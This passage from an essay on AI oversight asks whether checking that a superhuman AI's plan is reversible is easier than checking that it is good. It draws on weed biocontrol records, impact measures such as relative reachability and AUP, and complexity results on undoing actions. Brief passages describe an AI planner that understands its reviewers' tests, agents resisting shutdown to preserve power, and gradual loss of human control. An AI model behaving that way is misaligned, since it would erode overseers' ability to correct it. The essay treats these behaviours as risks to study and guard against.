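The forecast comes mainly from host-specificity tests. Researchers keep the insect in quarantine and offer it other plants to see whether it will feed, lay eggs and complete its development on them. They begin with the weed's closest relatives, which a specialist insect is most likely to accept, and then test more distant ones. They usually add crops and rare native species that people particularly want to protect.

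Robert Pemberton checked how well relatedness predicts the risk in *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (2000). He collected field records for 117 organisms, nearly all insects, that had become established in the continental United States, Hawaii and the Caribbean. Fifteen of the insects were using a total of 41 native plant species. Of these plants, 36 belonged to the same genus as the target weed and four more to closely allied genera. Only one of the 117 organisms was using a native plant unrelated to its target.

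Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed the worldwide record in *What magnitude are observed non-target impacts from weed biocontrol?* (2014). Of 512 agents released, more than 99% had no known significant adverse effect on other plants. They found some attack on 140 non-target plants, but most of it was minimal or minor.

The worst cases involved more than failures of testing. From the late 1960s, authorities in North America released a European weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, to control foreign thistles. Earlier tests had shown that it could also develop on native thistles, but the authorities accepted this, partly because few people then valued them much. Svata Louda and colleagues later reported in *Ecological Effects of an Insect Introduced for the Biological Control of Weeds* (1997) that the weevil was attacking native species and sharply reducing their seed. Reviewers had foreseen which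 plants were at risk, but they underestimated the damage and cared less about it than later reviewers did.

The second case is the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, which cleared huge areas of non-native prickly pear in Australia from the 1920s. The moth was safe to release there, but officials later took it to the Caribbean, where plants eaten by related moths grow wild. By 1989 it had spread to Florida, where it threatened native cacti.

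The 1% figure is probably too low as an estimate of all unforeseen harm. "No known effect" partly reflects how seldom anyone has looked. The tests also cover only what the insect eats, not what happens to the animals that eat the insect. *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations* (2006), by Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway, describes an example from Montana. Gall flies released against spotted knapweed kept to their target, as intended, but failed to control it. Their larvae became winter food for deer mice, and the number of mice rose, as did the number with signs of hantavirus, which can kill people.

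### Where foresight worked

Buckley scored how close a predicted number came to the actual one, while the weed reviews mostly counted serious harm, which is rarer and easier to avoid. This difference explains part of the gap between 44% and 99%, but the weed scientists also had advantages that impact assessors lacked.

Researchers testing insects for release asked nearly the same narrow question every time: what else will this insect eat? They used the family tree of plants to decide where to look first. They could experiment on the insect itself before releasing it, and it could not change its behavior in order to pass the test. They could also learn from about a century of earlier releases. An impact statement, by contrast, covers dozens of different kinds of effects at a site with its own peculiarities, and the people who write it often never find out whether they were right.

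The weed record is strong evidence that people can sometimes foresee permanent effects, but weaker evidence for reversibility checks. The regulators knew that nobody could undo a release, so they asked whether it would cause one specific harm. They succeeded by narrowing the desirability question, which suggests that a question's narrowness may matter more than whether it concerns harm or reversibility.

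A superhuman plan without precedent would have few of these advantages. Reviewers might be able to test some of its parts in isolation, and they would have records for parts that resemble earlier projects, but not for how the parts interact. The deer mice show the risk of relying on the parts alone. In this respect, such a plan looks more like the subject of an impact statement than like a weevil in quarantine. A further difficulty is that the planner may understand the reviewers' tests.

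Reviewers could also use AI forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still outperformed the best language models on its ForecastBench test, but it projected from the trend that the models would catch up in late 2026. Such tests can score only forecasts whose outcomes are known, so good results are limited evidence that a forecaster can predict what an unprecedented plan will make impossible in thirty years.

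## How much a reversibility check must know about human values

People can hardly ever undo a plan exactly, so even a reviewer with a perfect forecast would have to decide which changes count. Releasing the fish would permanently rearrange the mud on the lake bed, which nobody would mind, but it might also wipe out the minnow, which some residents would mind a great deal. A physical description of the lake doesn't show which change matters, so a reversibility check needs some knowledge of what people care about. It is easier than a desirability check in this respect only if it needs much less of that knowledge.

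### The bucket by the pool

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. A robot has to cross a shallow pool that has a bucket of water at its edge. It would get across fastest by running straight through and kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. Is the kick reversible?

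The robot's movements are the same in each of Armstrong's three examples, but whether their effect can be reversed depends on what people wanted the water for. If it was ordinary water and they only need roughly a bucketful, someone can refill the bucket from the pool. If it had been carefully balanced for an industrial process, restoring the exact balance of salts is possible but takes a lot of difficult work. If it came from the last bath somebody's adored husband took before he died, and they care about those particular molecules, nobody can ever restore them.

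A cautious designer might tell the robot to walk around the bucket whatever it contains. Armstrong answers that this rule can't be extended to all other actions. Nearly any action causes a huge and irreparable loss by some conceivable standard, so a robot that avoided all such losses would do almost nothing. If nobody cares about the bucket's contents and it is useful to kick it over, the robot has to be willing to do so, and only human preferences distinguish those cases from the others.

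Some people who discussed the example tried to solve it without using preferences. One suggested looking further ahead. If somebody is going to pour the water into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, a robot can recognise that the kick matters because of the explosion. Another suggested using the cost of replacement, since an expensive mixture is probably useful for many purposes. These ideas work fairly well for the industrial water but fail for the bath water, which leads to no explosion and costs nothing to replace with a physically similar bucketful.

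Armstrong thinks that measuring low impact requires knowing some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree that an action has little impact. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed impact measures, replied that they don't have to be free of values, as long as they need less information about human preferences than learning those preferences in general would. Armstrong said that he and Krakovna fully agreed.

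Krakovna also suggested that designers could supply this information by adjusting weights. If there is a fire at the far end of the pool, they can give side effects less weight relative to the task, so that the robot kicks the bucket out of the way and gets there sooner. If the bucket's contents are precious, they can give more weight to outcomes in which the contents survive. She thought designers could infer some of these weights from how people have already arranged the world. For example, a bucket left unattended in people's way probably doesn't contain anything precious.

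### Two formulas from 2018 and 2019

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world or what can still be done in it. Two early measures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show exactly where human values enter the calculation. Both compare the current state, *c*, with a baseline state, *b*, such as the state that would have followed if the AI agent had done nothing.

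Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with R(x, y), which measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In one version, R is simply the probability of ever arriving if the agent does its best. Another version also counts the time it takes. Relative reachability is the average loss over all *n* possible states *y*:

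(1/n) × Σ max(R(b, y) − R(c, y), 0)

The formula measures how much less reachable each state is now than it would have been in the baseline, and counts any gain in reachability as zero.

A seemingly simpler check, which asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, treats breaking one vase like breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness in a penalty for losing the baseline, which they tested in a small grid world where a box blocked the agent's path. The agent could take the shortest route and push the box permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and leave the box movable. Neither route allowed an exact return, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The penalty was therefore at its maximum in both cases, and the agent took the shortest route. Relative reachability penalized pushing the box into the corner more heavily,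 because that ruled out every state with the box elsewhere, and the agent took the longer route.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent has a task and a set of *m* auxiliary goals. It doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as an average:

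(1/m) × Σ |V(b, g) − V(c, g)|

Here V(x, g) is the most the agent could achieve of goal *g* starting from state *x*. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted to penalise gains too, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost anything. In their version, they add up the changes instead of averaging them, divide by the agent's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing, and multiply by a number λ (lambda) that the designer chooses. They subtract the result from the agent's reward for its task. Both groups also compare forecasts of what happens next, to catch delayed effects.

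### Where values enter

Krakovna and colleagues point out that both formulas are weighted sums that give every state or goal the same weight. They add that people often value some states much more than others, and that designers could learn the weights from human feedback.

The choice of weights can decide the verdict. Suppose the town can clear its algae either by releasing the fish or by dredging the lake, and that residents might later want three things back. The table gives invented probabilities that they could have each of them:

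| What residents might want | If the town does nothing | After the fish | After dredging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnows | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| Reed beds | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Wading birds | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The fish cause a loss of 0.8 on the first line and none on the others, so their average loss is about 0.27. Dredging causes losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of about 0.37. If the town approves only plans with an average loss below 0.30, it approves the fish and rejects the dredging.

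Now suppose the minnows get a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. The fish score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and dredging scores 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.26. The town now rejects the fish and approves the dredging, although the forecasts are the same.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because whoever describes the states still makes a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a biologist lists the minnows separately for each of the lake's three bays, and all three populations face the same risks. The list now has five lines instead of three. With equal weights, the fish score 2.4 ÷ 5 = 0.48 and dredging scores 1.3 ÷ 5 = 0.26, the same as if someone had decided that minnows mattered three times as much as reeds. If the biologist leaves the minnows out, the fish score zero.

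Measuring a plan's effects by their physical size doesn't show how much they matter to people. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat Armstrong's example of an AI system that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If the system measured impact by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the more ordinary case of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It has a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of something harmless. If the penalty is raised far enough, the system shuts the plant down.

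Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, agents with either of the two measures pushed the sushi off the belt to keep it from being eaten. They left it alone when the baseline was what would have happened without them. But that baseline can also be a bad standard. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash, so the baseline would not penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. In the lake example, the town has to decide whether to judge the fish against today's lake or against the lake after ten more years of algae. If the algae would have killed the minnows anyway, the second baseline would not penalise their loss.

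A reversibility check must also specify whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that both formulas can show no change while an AI assistant steadily reduces a bystander's influence, because the same states remain reachable with someone else's help. If the planner could bring the minnows back but the residents no longer could, a measure of what anyone could reach would miss the residents' loss. The paper favours measuring how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens next. This catches the loss, but someone must first decide which bystanders to include.

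### Shah's three-way conflict

In an online discussion with Turner in 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a general claim about all such measures. He wanted an impact measure to have three properties:

- it doesn't depend on human values;
- it rules out every catastrophic plan;
- it still lets an AI system do useful work.

Shah believed that no measure could have all three. He said he hadn't proved this or given an argument strong enough to convince everyone. He meant it as a challenge that anyone proposing a new measure should answer.

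It is easy to achieve two of three goals: safety, useful work, and not needing to know human values. A large fixed penalty for any action requires no knowledge of human values and prevents every catastrophe the system could cause by acting, but the system never acts. With no penalty, the system can do useful work, but nothing stops it from causing a catastrophe. A designer who knew everything about human values could make the system both safe and useful, but would have little need for an impact measure.

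Shah's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at Go extremely highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure without any information about values would have to give the program the same score in that world as in ours, so it would either permit a catastrophe there or block harmless work here.

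If "every catastrophic plan" covers everything anyone could conceivably regard as a catastrophe, this is close to a proof, because for any useful action one can invent values that make it disastrous. Turner's main reply was that people don't have values like that. For example, a program that wins at Go still leaves people able to beat it later, if only by switching it off, so the loss would be permanent only for people whose goal was never to lose even once. He argued that real catastrophes, unlike harmless events, destroy the ability to achieve many different goals at once, so a measure could detect them without knowing which goals people have.

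This reply relies on a claim about human values, so it doesn't quite refute Shah. But the claim is short and general, and a designer could accept it without knowing whether people value minnows.

The lake example supports Turner's claim for the worst disasters. Suppose a chemical spill left only a 10% chance of restoring each of the minnows, the reeds and the birds. The loss would be 0.9 on every line, and the score would be 0.9 under any weights, because a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest entries. For the same reason, a plan that causes only small losses on every line passes under any weights. The residents still need a reasonable list, but they need to agree on weights only for plans that cause large losses on some lines and small losses on others, as with the fish and the dredging.

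Turner and colleagues also tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They chose the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about what the designers wanted. Five of these goals were still enough for AUP to avoid the side effects. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, AUP might have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects".

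The result is striking, but the grids made it easier to achieve. They contained only a few objects, and the designers had already decided that states would describe things like the position of the crate. Almost any goal defined on such states involves the crate. Random goals for a real lake would mostly concern the positions of particular grains of mud. Turner and colleagues speculated that when an agent sees only part of its environment, a small set of "somewhat task-relevant" goals would make it cautious, but someone has to decide which goals are relevant.

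### Catastrophes that leave most options open

Turner's reply works less well for harms that are severe but narrow. If a plan kills one resident, the loss is permanent, but nearly every other goal in the town remains as achievable as before, so an average over many random goals would hardly change. To catch the harm, the reviewer has to give human life a large weight, and that weight comes from human values. It is easy to supply because almost everybody agrees on it, but people agree much less about how much weight to give the last population of a native minnow.

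One participant in the 2018 discussion raised the case of extreme suffering. People may want never to cause it, even if it later ends and leaves their options intact. Turner replied that people want as little suffering as possible, and a single instance doesn't permanently defeat that goal. He considered an impact measure successful if people can recover from the bad things an agent does. He also expected that an agent under AUP would seldom have a reason to cause such suffering. His reply is consistent, but a separate limit on severity would have to address temporary harm, however terrible.

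Turner also challenged his critics to describe a terrible outcome with low impact by an objective measure, since he hadn't seen one. Another participant suggested a gradual loss of control to AI systems, much like the slow deterioration Christiano described, and asked how its objective impact was greater than that of the help people had wanted. Turner answered that limits on each system's impact would slow the process, and that under a good measure the combined effect of many systems wouldn't exceed the sum of their individual limits. That would help, but he only hoped a measure could have this property and hadn't proved that any did.

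When discussing Armstrong's bucket example, Turner said that talking about molecules missed the point, because AUP puts very little weight on literal reversibility. AUP is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. This is a reasonable defence of AUP, but it makes AUP a weaker substitute for a reversibility check, since a reviewer of the lake plan needs to know both whether the planner has gained power and whether the town can get its minnows back.

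Turner thought that human values would also influence an AUP agent through the possibility of being switched off. People are more likely to switch off an agent that does things they dislike, and being switched off changes what the agent can achieve, so the penalty discourages such actions without a designer having to list what people dislike. Shah welcomed this, but pointed out that the more the agent's safety depended on human approval, the less value-free its measure was. He also thought that approval would capture only some of what people want.

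Turner didn't claim that AUP was ready for a very capable AI system. He had worked on it for about two months and objected mainly to calling the remaining problems insoluble, since similar predictions about impact measures had been wrong before. But in 2021, Krakovna told AXRP that she mostly agreed with Shah that a useful measure couldn't be free of values. She thought people could put their preferences into the description of states, the weights or both. She wasn't certain this would be easier than learning human values in general, but she thought a separate term for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

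### Whether partial knowledge is easier to get

Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that learning what counts as impact is easier than learning everything people value. First, overestimating an impact usually only means rejecting a useful plan. Second, rough indicators can be good enough. People would call the disappearance of the moon a huge impact even if they didn't care about the moon itself, because so much else would change with it. Third, people agree about impact more than they agree about value. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have recognised the invasion of Poland as high-impact.

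The third reason works well for invasions, but the bath water shows that people can also disagree about impact. For such cases, Naiff and Goel suggest the cautious rule of counting an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anybody. In the lake example, the town would take the higher of each plan's two scores, 0.48 for the fish and 0.37 for dredging, and reject both. The rule lets residents avoid arguing about weights, but it leaves the algae in the lake. If the town also consulted someone who treasured the algae, it might have to reject every plan for clearing the lake. Armstrong's objection to always walking around the bucket applies here too, so the town would have to decide whose concerns are reasonable enough to include.

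Some of this knowledge might come from the current state of the world. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Shah and others that assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an AI system can infer what they care about from those surroundings. A planner could learn from the jetties and boats that the town values swimming and fishing. It would learn less about how much the town values the minnows, because nobody has had to do anything to keep them there.

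*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to measure a person's power by how reliably they could achieve each possible goal, without deciding which goals are worth having. Under its neutrality axiom, only the levels of these abilities matter, not the goals they belong to. Another axiom is that moving ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.

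Adding up the squares of the abilities satisfies these axioms. Suppose a resident has a 50% chance of being able to restore the minnows and the same chance for the reeds. The total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a plan makes restoring the reeds certain and restoring the minnows impossible, the total rises to 1. By this measure the plan has doubled the resident's power, even if the resident cares only about minnows. The measure is neutral between goals, but giving extra weight to reliable abilities is still a value judgement, and so is choosing what counts as a separate goal, as with the three bays.

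*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but keeps values in the method, letting designers replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring functions. It also replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs, which yields formal guarantees about how often violations occur. This eases a practical problem described by Lindner and colleagues, that setting λ too low fails to prevent harm and setting it too high stops the agent from working. How useful the guarantees are depends on what the designers choose to score and what they count as a violation.

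*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) is closer to a desirability check. It compares an agent's performance with a baseline value, whereas impact measures use a baseline to measure how much the agent has changed the world. Applying such a definition requires judging how well things are going, a judgement that a reversibility check was meant to postpone.

If the town wrote down the things it wanted to be able to recover, with rough weights, it could use the same list for the fish, the dredging and whatever the planner proposed next year. A desirability check would require a new judgement of each outcome. The list works as long as new plans threaten familiar things, but a superhuman planner might threaten something that nobody had thought to list because it had never been in danger. Few residents would mention a dark night sky, for instance, until a planner proposed to light the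 lake with mirrors in orbit.

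## How hard it is to establish that an undo exists

Suppose the town has finished its list and everyone agrees on what would count as restoring the lake. A reviewer still has to find out whether any sequence of actions would restore it. For a real lake, that depends on biology that nobody fully understands. Computer scientists have studied the same question in models whose rules they know completely, so they can prove how hard it is. In several of these models, finding out whether an earlier state can be restored is exactly as hard as planning.

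### States, actions and degrees of difficulty

The simplest of these models is classical planning. A state is a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the outlet has a barrier" or "the boat is on the water". An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Launching the boat, for example, requires the boat to be on its trailer, and it makes "the boat is on the water" true and "the boat is on its trailer" false. A planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, which is a list of facts that should hold at the end.

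These rules are simple, but the number of possible states doubles with every fact. Forty facts already allow about a trillion states.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows as their descriptions get longer. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. Computers can usually cope with that. Four harder classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it:

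- **NP**: a yes answer always has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may take exponentially long.
- **EXPTIME**: a computer can solve the problem in exponential time, which may double with each added fact.
- **EXPSPACE**: a computer can solve the problem with an exponential amount of memory.

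A problem is *hard* for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Researchers have proved that EXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. Most believe the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

### As hard as planning

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues showed in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (2020) that deciding whether an action in classical planning has an undo plan is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is also PSPACE-complete.

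Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, extended the comparison to actions with uncertain effects. A haul of the nets may catch the fish or miss them, so a fixed sequence of steps may not be enough to undo the release. The town then needs a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each state that might arise. Med, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning*, studied hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. They call the undo question there "as hard as planning", which was already the known pattern in the other two models.

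| Model | Does any plan reach the goal? | Is the action reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning, certain effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain effects, guaranteed success | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Hierarchical planning, tasks in a fixed order | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

It is easy to see why the undo question is no harder than planning: it is a planning problem with the earlier state as its goal. The less obvious half is that it is no easier. Med and colleagues prove this by hiding an arbitrary planning problem inside an undo question:

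1. Take any planning problem, with its starting state and its goal.
2. Give every variable in the problem an extra value, "undefined".
3. Add a start action. It is available only when every variable is undefined, and it sets up the problem's starting state.
4. Add an end action. It is available only when the goal holds, and it makes every variable undefined again.
5. Ask whether the start action is reversible.

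Only the end action leads back to the state in which everything is undefined, and nobody can take it before reaching the goal. The start action is therefore reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution. The translation takes polynomial time, so a fast method for deciding whether an action can be undone would also give a fast method for deciding whether a planning problem has a solution.

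A coin-operated puzzle that returned the coin to anyone who solved it would work in the same way. To know whether you can get your coin back, you have to know whether the puzzle, which could be any puzzle, has a solution. The 2026 proof for hierarchical planning uses a similar pair of actions, plus a reset task that restores the original task list.

The construction is artificial, but some real commitments resemble it. If the town pays a deposit on a dredger that is refundable only when the work is finished on time, it can't tell whether it will get the money back without working out whether it can meet the deadline.

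### Checking a stated goal takes one simulation

A reviewer, unlike a planner, already has the plan. Suppose someone has written down the goal as a list of facts: no algae, living minnows, and money left in the budget. If the effects of every action are certain, the reviewer can apply the steps one by one to today's state and see whether those facts hold at the end. A 50-step plan takes 50 updates. To check whether the same plan is reversible, the reviewer has to determine whether any sequence of actions leads back to today's state, when there may be trillions of possible states to search.

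In this model, desirability is much easier to check than reversibility, which counts against the view that reversibility is inherently the simpler question. Only two things can make reversibility easier to check.

The first is the goal. One simulation is enough only because somebody has already done the hard part, which is turning "good, all things considered" into a list of facts. Checking for an undo needs no such list, since the earlier state can serve as the goal. People still have to decide how close to that state is close enough, but as with the bucket and the minnows, they may not need to know as much about their values to decide this as they would to state fully what they want.

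The second is the planner, which can supply the undo plan along with the plan.

The comparison would also change if only the best available plan counted as desirable. Deciding whether a shorter plan reaches the same goal is PSPACE-complete too, so the reviewer would face a hard search for either question. But reviewers usually want to know only whether a plan is good enough.

### What a supplied undo plan saves

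If the starting state is known and effects are certain, a supplied undo plan removes almost all of the difficulty. The reviewer simulates the plan and then the undo plan, and compares the result with the starting state. For a 50-step plan with a 60-step undo plan, this takes 110 updates. Checking reversibility this way takes about as much computation as checking that a plan reaches a stated goal, and it doesn't require anyone to state a goal.

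Some undo plans are too long to be useful. For example, a button might advance a 40-digit binary counter by one, with the counter returning to zero after its highest number. The only way to undo one press is to press the button another 2⁴⁰ − 1 times, which is more than a trillion. The general question isn't known to be in NP because the undo plan, which would serve as the certificate, can be too long for anyone to read. A reviewer can avoid this problem by limiting the length of undo plans. For one starting state and a polynomial limit, deciding whether an undo plan exists drops to NP. The limit would exclude some plans that are technically reversible, but an undo plan with a trillion steps would have little practical value.

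The reviewer saves less work when unsure of the starting state. If 40 relevant yes-or-no facts are unknown, the undo plan may have to work from any of about a trillion states, and the claim of reversibility is false if the plan fails from even one of them. No known method can always find such a state quickly.

A policy can adapt to what the town finds, but it is harder to check. Med and colleagues show that a computer can verify a given undo policy for many starting states in exponential time. Deciding whether any single policy guarantees a return to each of those states is EXPTIME-hard. It may be even harder than that, since their best upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

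Establishing that an undo exists is hard partly because different starting states can become identical during the undo. Suppose one policy has to restore both lakes that had minnows before the release and lakes that had none, and it begins by draining the lake. The drained lakes look identical, so a policy that goes only by the current state can't restock only the ones that had minnows. A written record would solve this problem, because the record is part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi demand a full record of the earlier state, which serves the same purpose.

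Med and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reversibility for actions with uncertain effects. Under *weak* reversibility, each possible result of the action has some route back, but the route may depend on luck. Under *strong* reversibility, the policy can still get back from every state it might reach. Checking weak reversibility is only PSPACE-complete, even when one policy has to cover many starting states. But weak reversibility offers much less protection, because an undo plan that works only if a storm happens to block the outlet would qualify.

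Even the strong promise allows any number of attempts. If each sweep of the nets has a one in ten chance of catching the last fish, the removal counts as guaranteed because the crew can always go out again. A real crew may run out of money first, but the model reflects this only if money is among the facts it includes.

Establishing whether an undo exists is much easier if we restrict where it may come from. Med and colleagues consider a case in hierarchical planning where only the steps already waiting in the plan may undo an action. A computer can then check in polynomial time whether following those steps in order restores the earlier state. A reviewer could impose a similar rule by requiring a complete written undo plan beforehand.

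Reversibility can be harder to establish when the question is more general. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) studied reversibility for action schemas, which are templates such as "move any object to any place", rather than for single actions. Some of the resulting tasks are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve them in every case.

### When a return trip is easier to find

The match between undoing and planning doesn't hold in vector addition systems, which track quantities, whereas classical planning tracks facts. A state is a row of whole numbers, such as the town's boats, nets and dollars, and each action adds or subtracts fixed amounts. No number may fall below zero, so the town can't spend money it doesn't have. The numbers have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many states.

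For decades, nobody knew whether a procedure could decide if one state can lead to another in such a system. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that one exists, but nobody knew how hard the problem was until 2021, when two groups independently found that it is Ackermann-complete. *Jérôme Leroux*, an ETAPS conference page about the researcher behind one of the two results, summarizes this history.

*Reachability in VASS Extended with Integer Counters* (Bizière, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2026) defines the scale behind that name as a series of functions, each built by repeating the one before. The first doubles a number *n*. The second repeats the doubling *n* times to give 2ⁿ. The third gives a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below. For *n* = 5, the result already has 19,729 digits. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows every function in the series.

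Leroux (2013), in *Vector Addition System Reversible Reachability Problem*, asked instead whether two states can each lead to the other. This mutual reachability problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so its worst case is still far beyond any practical method, though vastly easier than that of the one-way problem.

The reason is a limit on route length. Leroux proved that if routes exist in both directions, then some route each way is at most doubly exponential in length, meaning that the exponent is itself exponential. A computer can count that high with exponential memory, so it can search every route up to that length. One-way routes have no such limit. When a return is possible, there are loops with no net effect, which Leroux uses to replace very long detours with shorter ones.

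This result applies directly to a reviewer checking a given plan. The plan already leads from the earlier state to the later one, so a way back exists exactly when the two states are mutually reachable. In these systems, deciding whether a plan is reversible is therefore far easier than deciding whether any plan leads to an exact target.

The construction with a start and an end action can't close this gap, because no action in a vector addition system can test whether a quantity is exactly zero. Suppose the goal is to have exactly five nets. An end action can require five nets and remove them, but a crew with seven could also perform it and would have two left over. The construction can express a goal of *at least* five nets. Leroux's hardness proof uses a pair of actions like this, and planning for "at least" goals is also EXPSPACE-complete. The undo question is therefore as hard as planning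 for "at least" goals and easier than planning for exact ones.

When a plan comes without an undo plan, determining whether an undo exists can therefore be easier than planning. But these results don't make it easier than checking a written plan against a stated goal, which takes a single simulation.

These systems also allow proofs that one state can't lead to another. Leroux had shown in earlier work that whenever this is so, the first state has some property that the second lacks and that no action can destroy. The property can be described using only simple arithmetic with addition. "There are no minnows" would be such a property if no available action could bring any in. A reviewer could in principle ask the planner for a proof whichever way the answer goes, although the proof isn't guaranteed to be short.

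### When moving is easier to establish than moving back

Control theory studies systems that change continuously, such as aircraft and chemical plants. One of its results, which concerns two properties of these systems, supports the opposite conclusion. A system is *accessible* from a state if the states it can reach from there fill some region, however small, instead of only a line or a surface. It is *controllable* from that state if the state itself lies inside the region, so that an operator can move the system away from it in every direction.

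Lewis (2012), in *Fundamental problems in geometric control theory*, gives an example with three quantities, which start at zero. The operator directly sets how fast *x* and *y* change. The third quantity, *z*, changes at the rate

x² + αy²

where α is a fixed number. If α is 1, the rate is never negative, so *z* can rise but can't fall whatever the operator does. The system is accessible but not controllable. If α is −1, the operator can lower *z* again by making *y* larger than *x*.

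In *Controllability Is Harder to Decide Than Accessibility* (1988), Eduardo Sontag proved that, for one class of control systems, a computer can decide accessibility in polynomial time, but deciding controllability is NP-hard. A reviewer who tested only accessibility to save time would pass the system with α = 1, even though every increase in *z* is permanent.

Another of Lewis's examples shows why a list of the available controls may not be enough. Here *z* changes at the rate

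x²(1 + u/2)

where *u* is one of the controls and can take any value between −c and c. If c is less than 2, the bracket is always positive and *z* can never fall. If c is greater than 2, the operator can bring it back down. The same controls are available in both cases, and only their strength differs. Similarly, the town may own the right boats and still be unable to remove the fish, if they breed faster than the boats can catch them.

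Whether it is easier to establish that a system can return to an earlier state or that it can reach a new one depends on the system's rules, which a reviewer would have to know first. Nothing here suggests that either is easier in general.

### Reversibility checks in practice

Worst-case results don't establish how often the hard cases occur. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. In contingent planning, a plan may include observations and branch on their results. The method looks for a branching plan that leads from every state an action could produce back to the state before the action. There are usually too many states to list, so the method treats facts the action didn't involve as unknown but unchanged, then tracks whether the undo plan changes any of them.

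The branches are sometimes essential. In one test problem, a satellite carries instruments that lose their calibration when they are switched back on. A plan to undo switching an instrument off must therefore also turn the satellite towards a calibration target, and the turn it needs depends on where the satellite was pointing.

Daum and colleagues concentrated on a looser property they call rectifiability. An action is rectifiable if it is always possible to reach a state in which every fact that was true before the action is true again, possibly along with others. In a problem about watching films, nobody can undo rewinding, because no action makes the fact "rewound" false again. But rewinding is rectifiable, because it removes only the fact that the counter stands at zero, and resetting the counter restores that fact.

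This looser check assumes that an extra true fact never does harm. That holds in the test problems, which never require a fact to be false. It wouldn't hold for the lake, where the extra fact might be "weeds cover the bottom".

They tested actions from 35 domains used in international planning competitions between 1998 and 2014, which produced 48,800 planning tasks. They limited each run of the planner to ten minutes and four gigabytes of memory. In nine domains, a simple test for actions with an immediate inverse settled every case, so the planner wasn't needed. The planner found undo plans in four more domains. In another 17, it proved that many actions were not rectifiable, though it did so reliably in only six. In the remaining five, it added little or nothing to the results of the simple test.

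When the method found an undo plan, it usually took less than a second, although two satellite problems took more than four minutes each. Of the proofs that no undo plan existed, 99% needed only a quick preliminary analysis and no real search. The tasks it solved had on average 93 relevant facts that the action didn't touch, far too many to check state by state.

Some of the negative answers were too cautious. In a domain about rearranging genomes, every action is reversible in every state that can occur, but the method rejected many of these actions because it couldn't rule out some impossible states. A reviewer who relied on it would have refused safe actions.

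The most practical test involved cloud computing. Ingo Weber and colleagues had earlier described 35 operations that administrators use to manage virtual machines and disks on Amazon's servers. Some have lasting side effects that depend on the circumstances. For instance, resizing a machine requires stopping and restarting it, which may overwrite settings that nobody can restore. The team's tool checked all 35 operations with about 3 seconds of planning time, but it skipped some states, so its answers weren't guaranteed to be correct. The new method took about 15 seconds and classified every operation correctly, with a guarantee.

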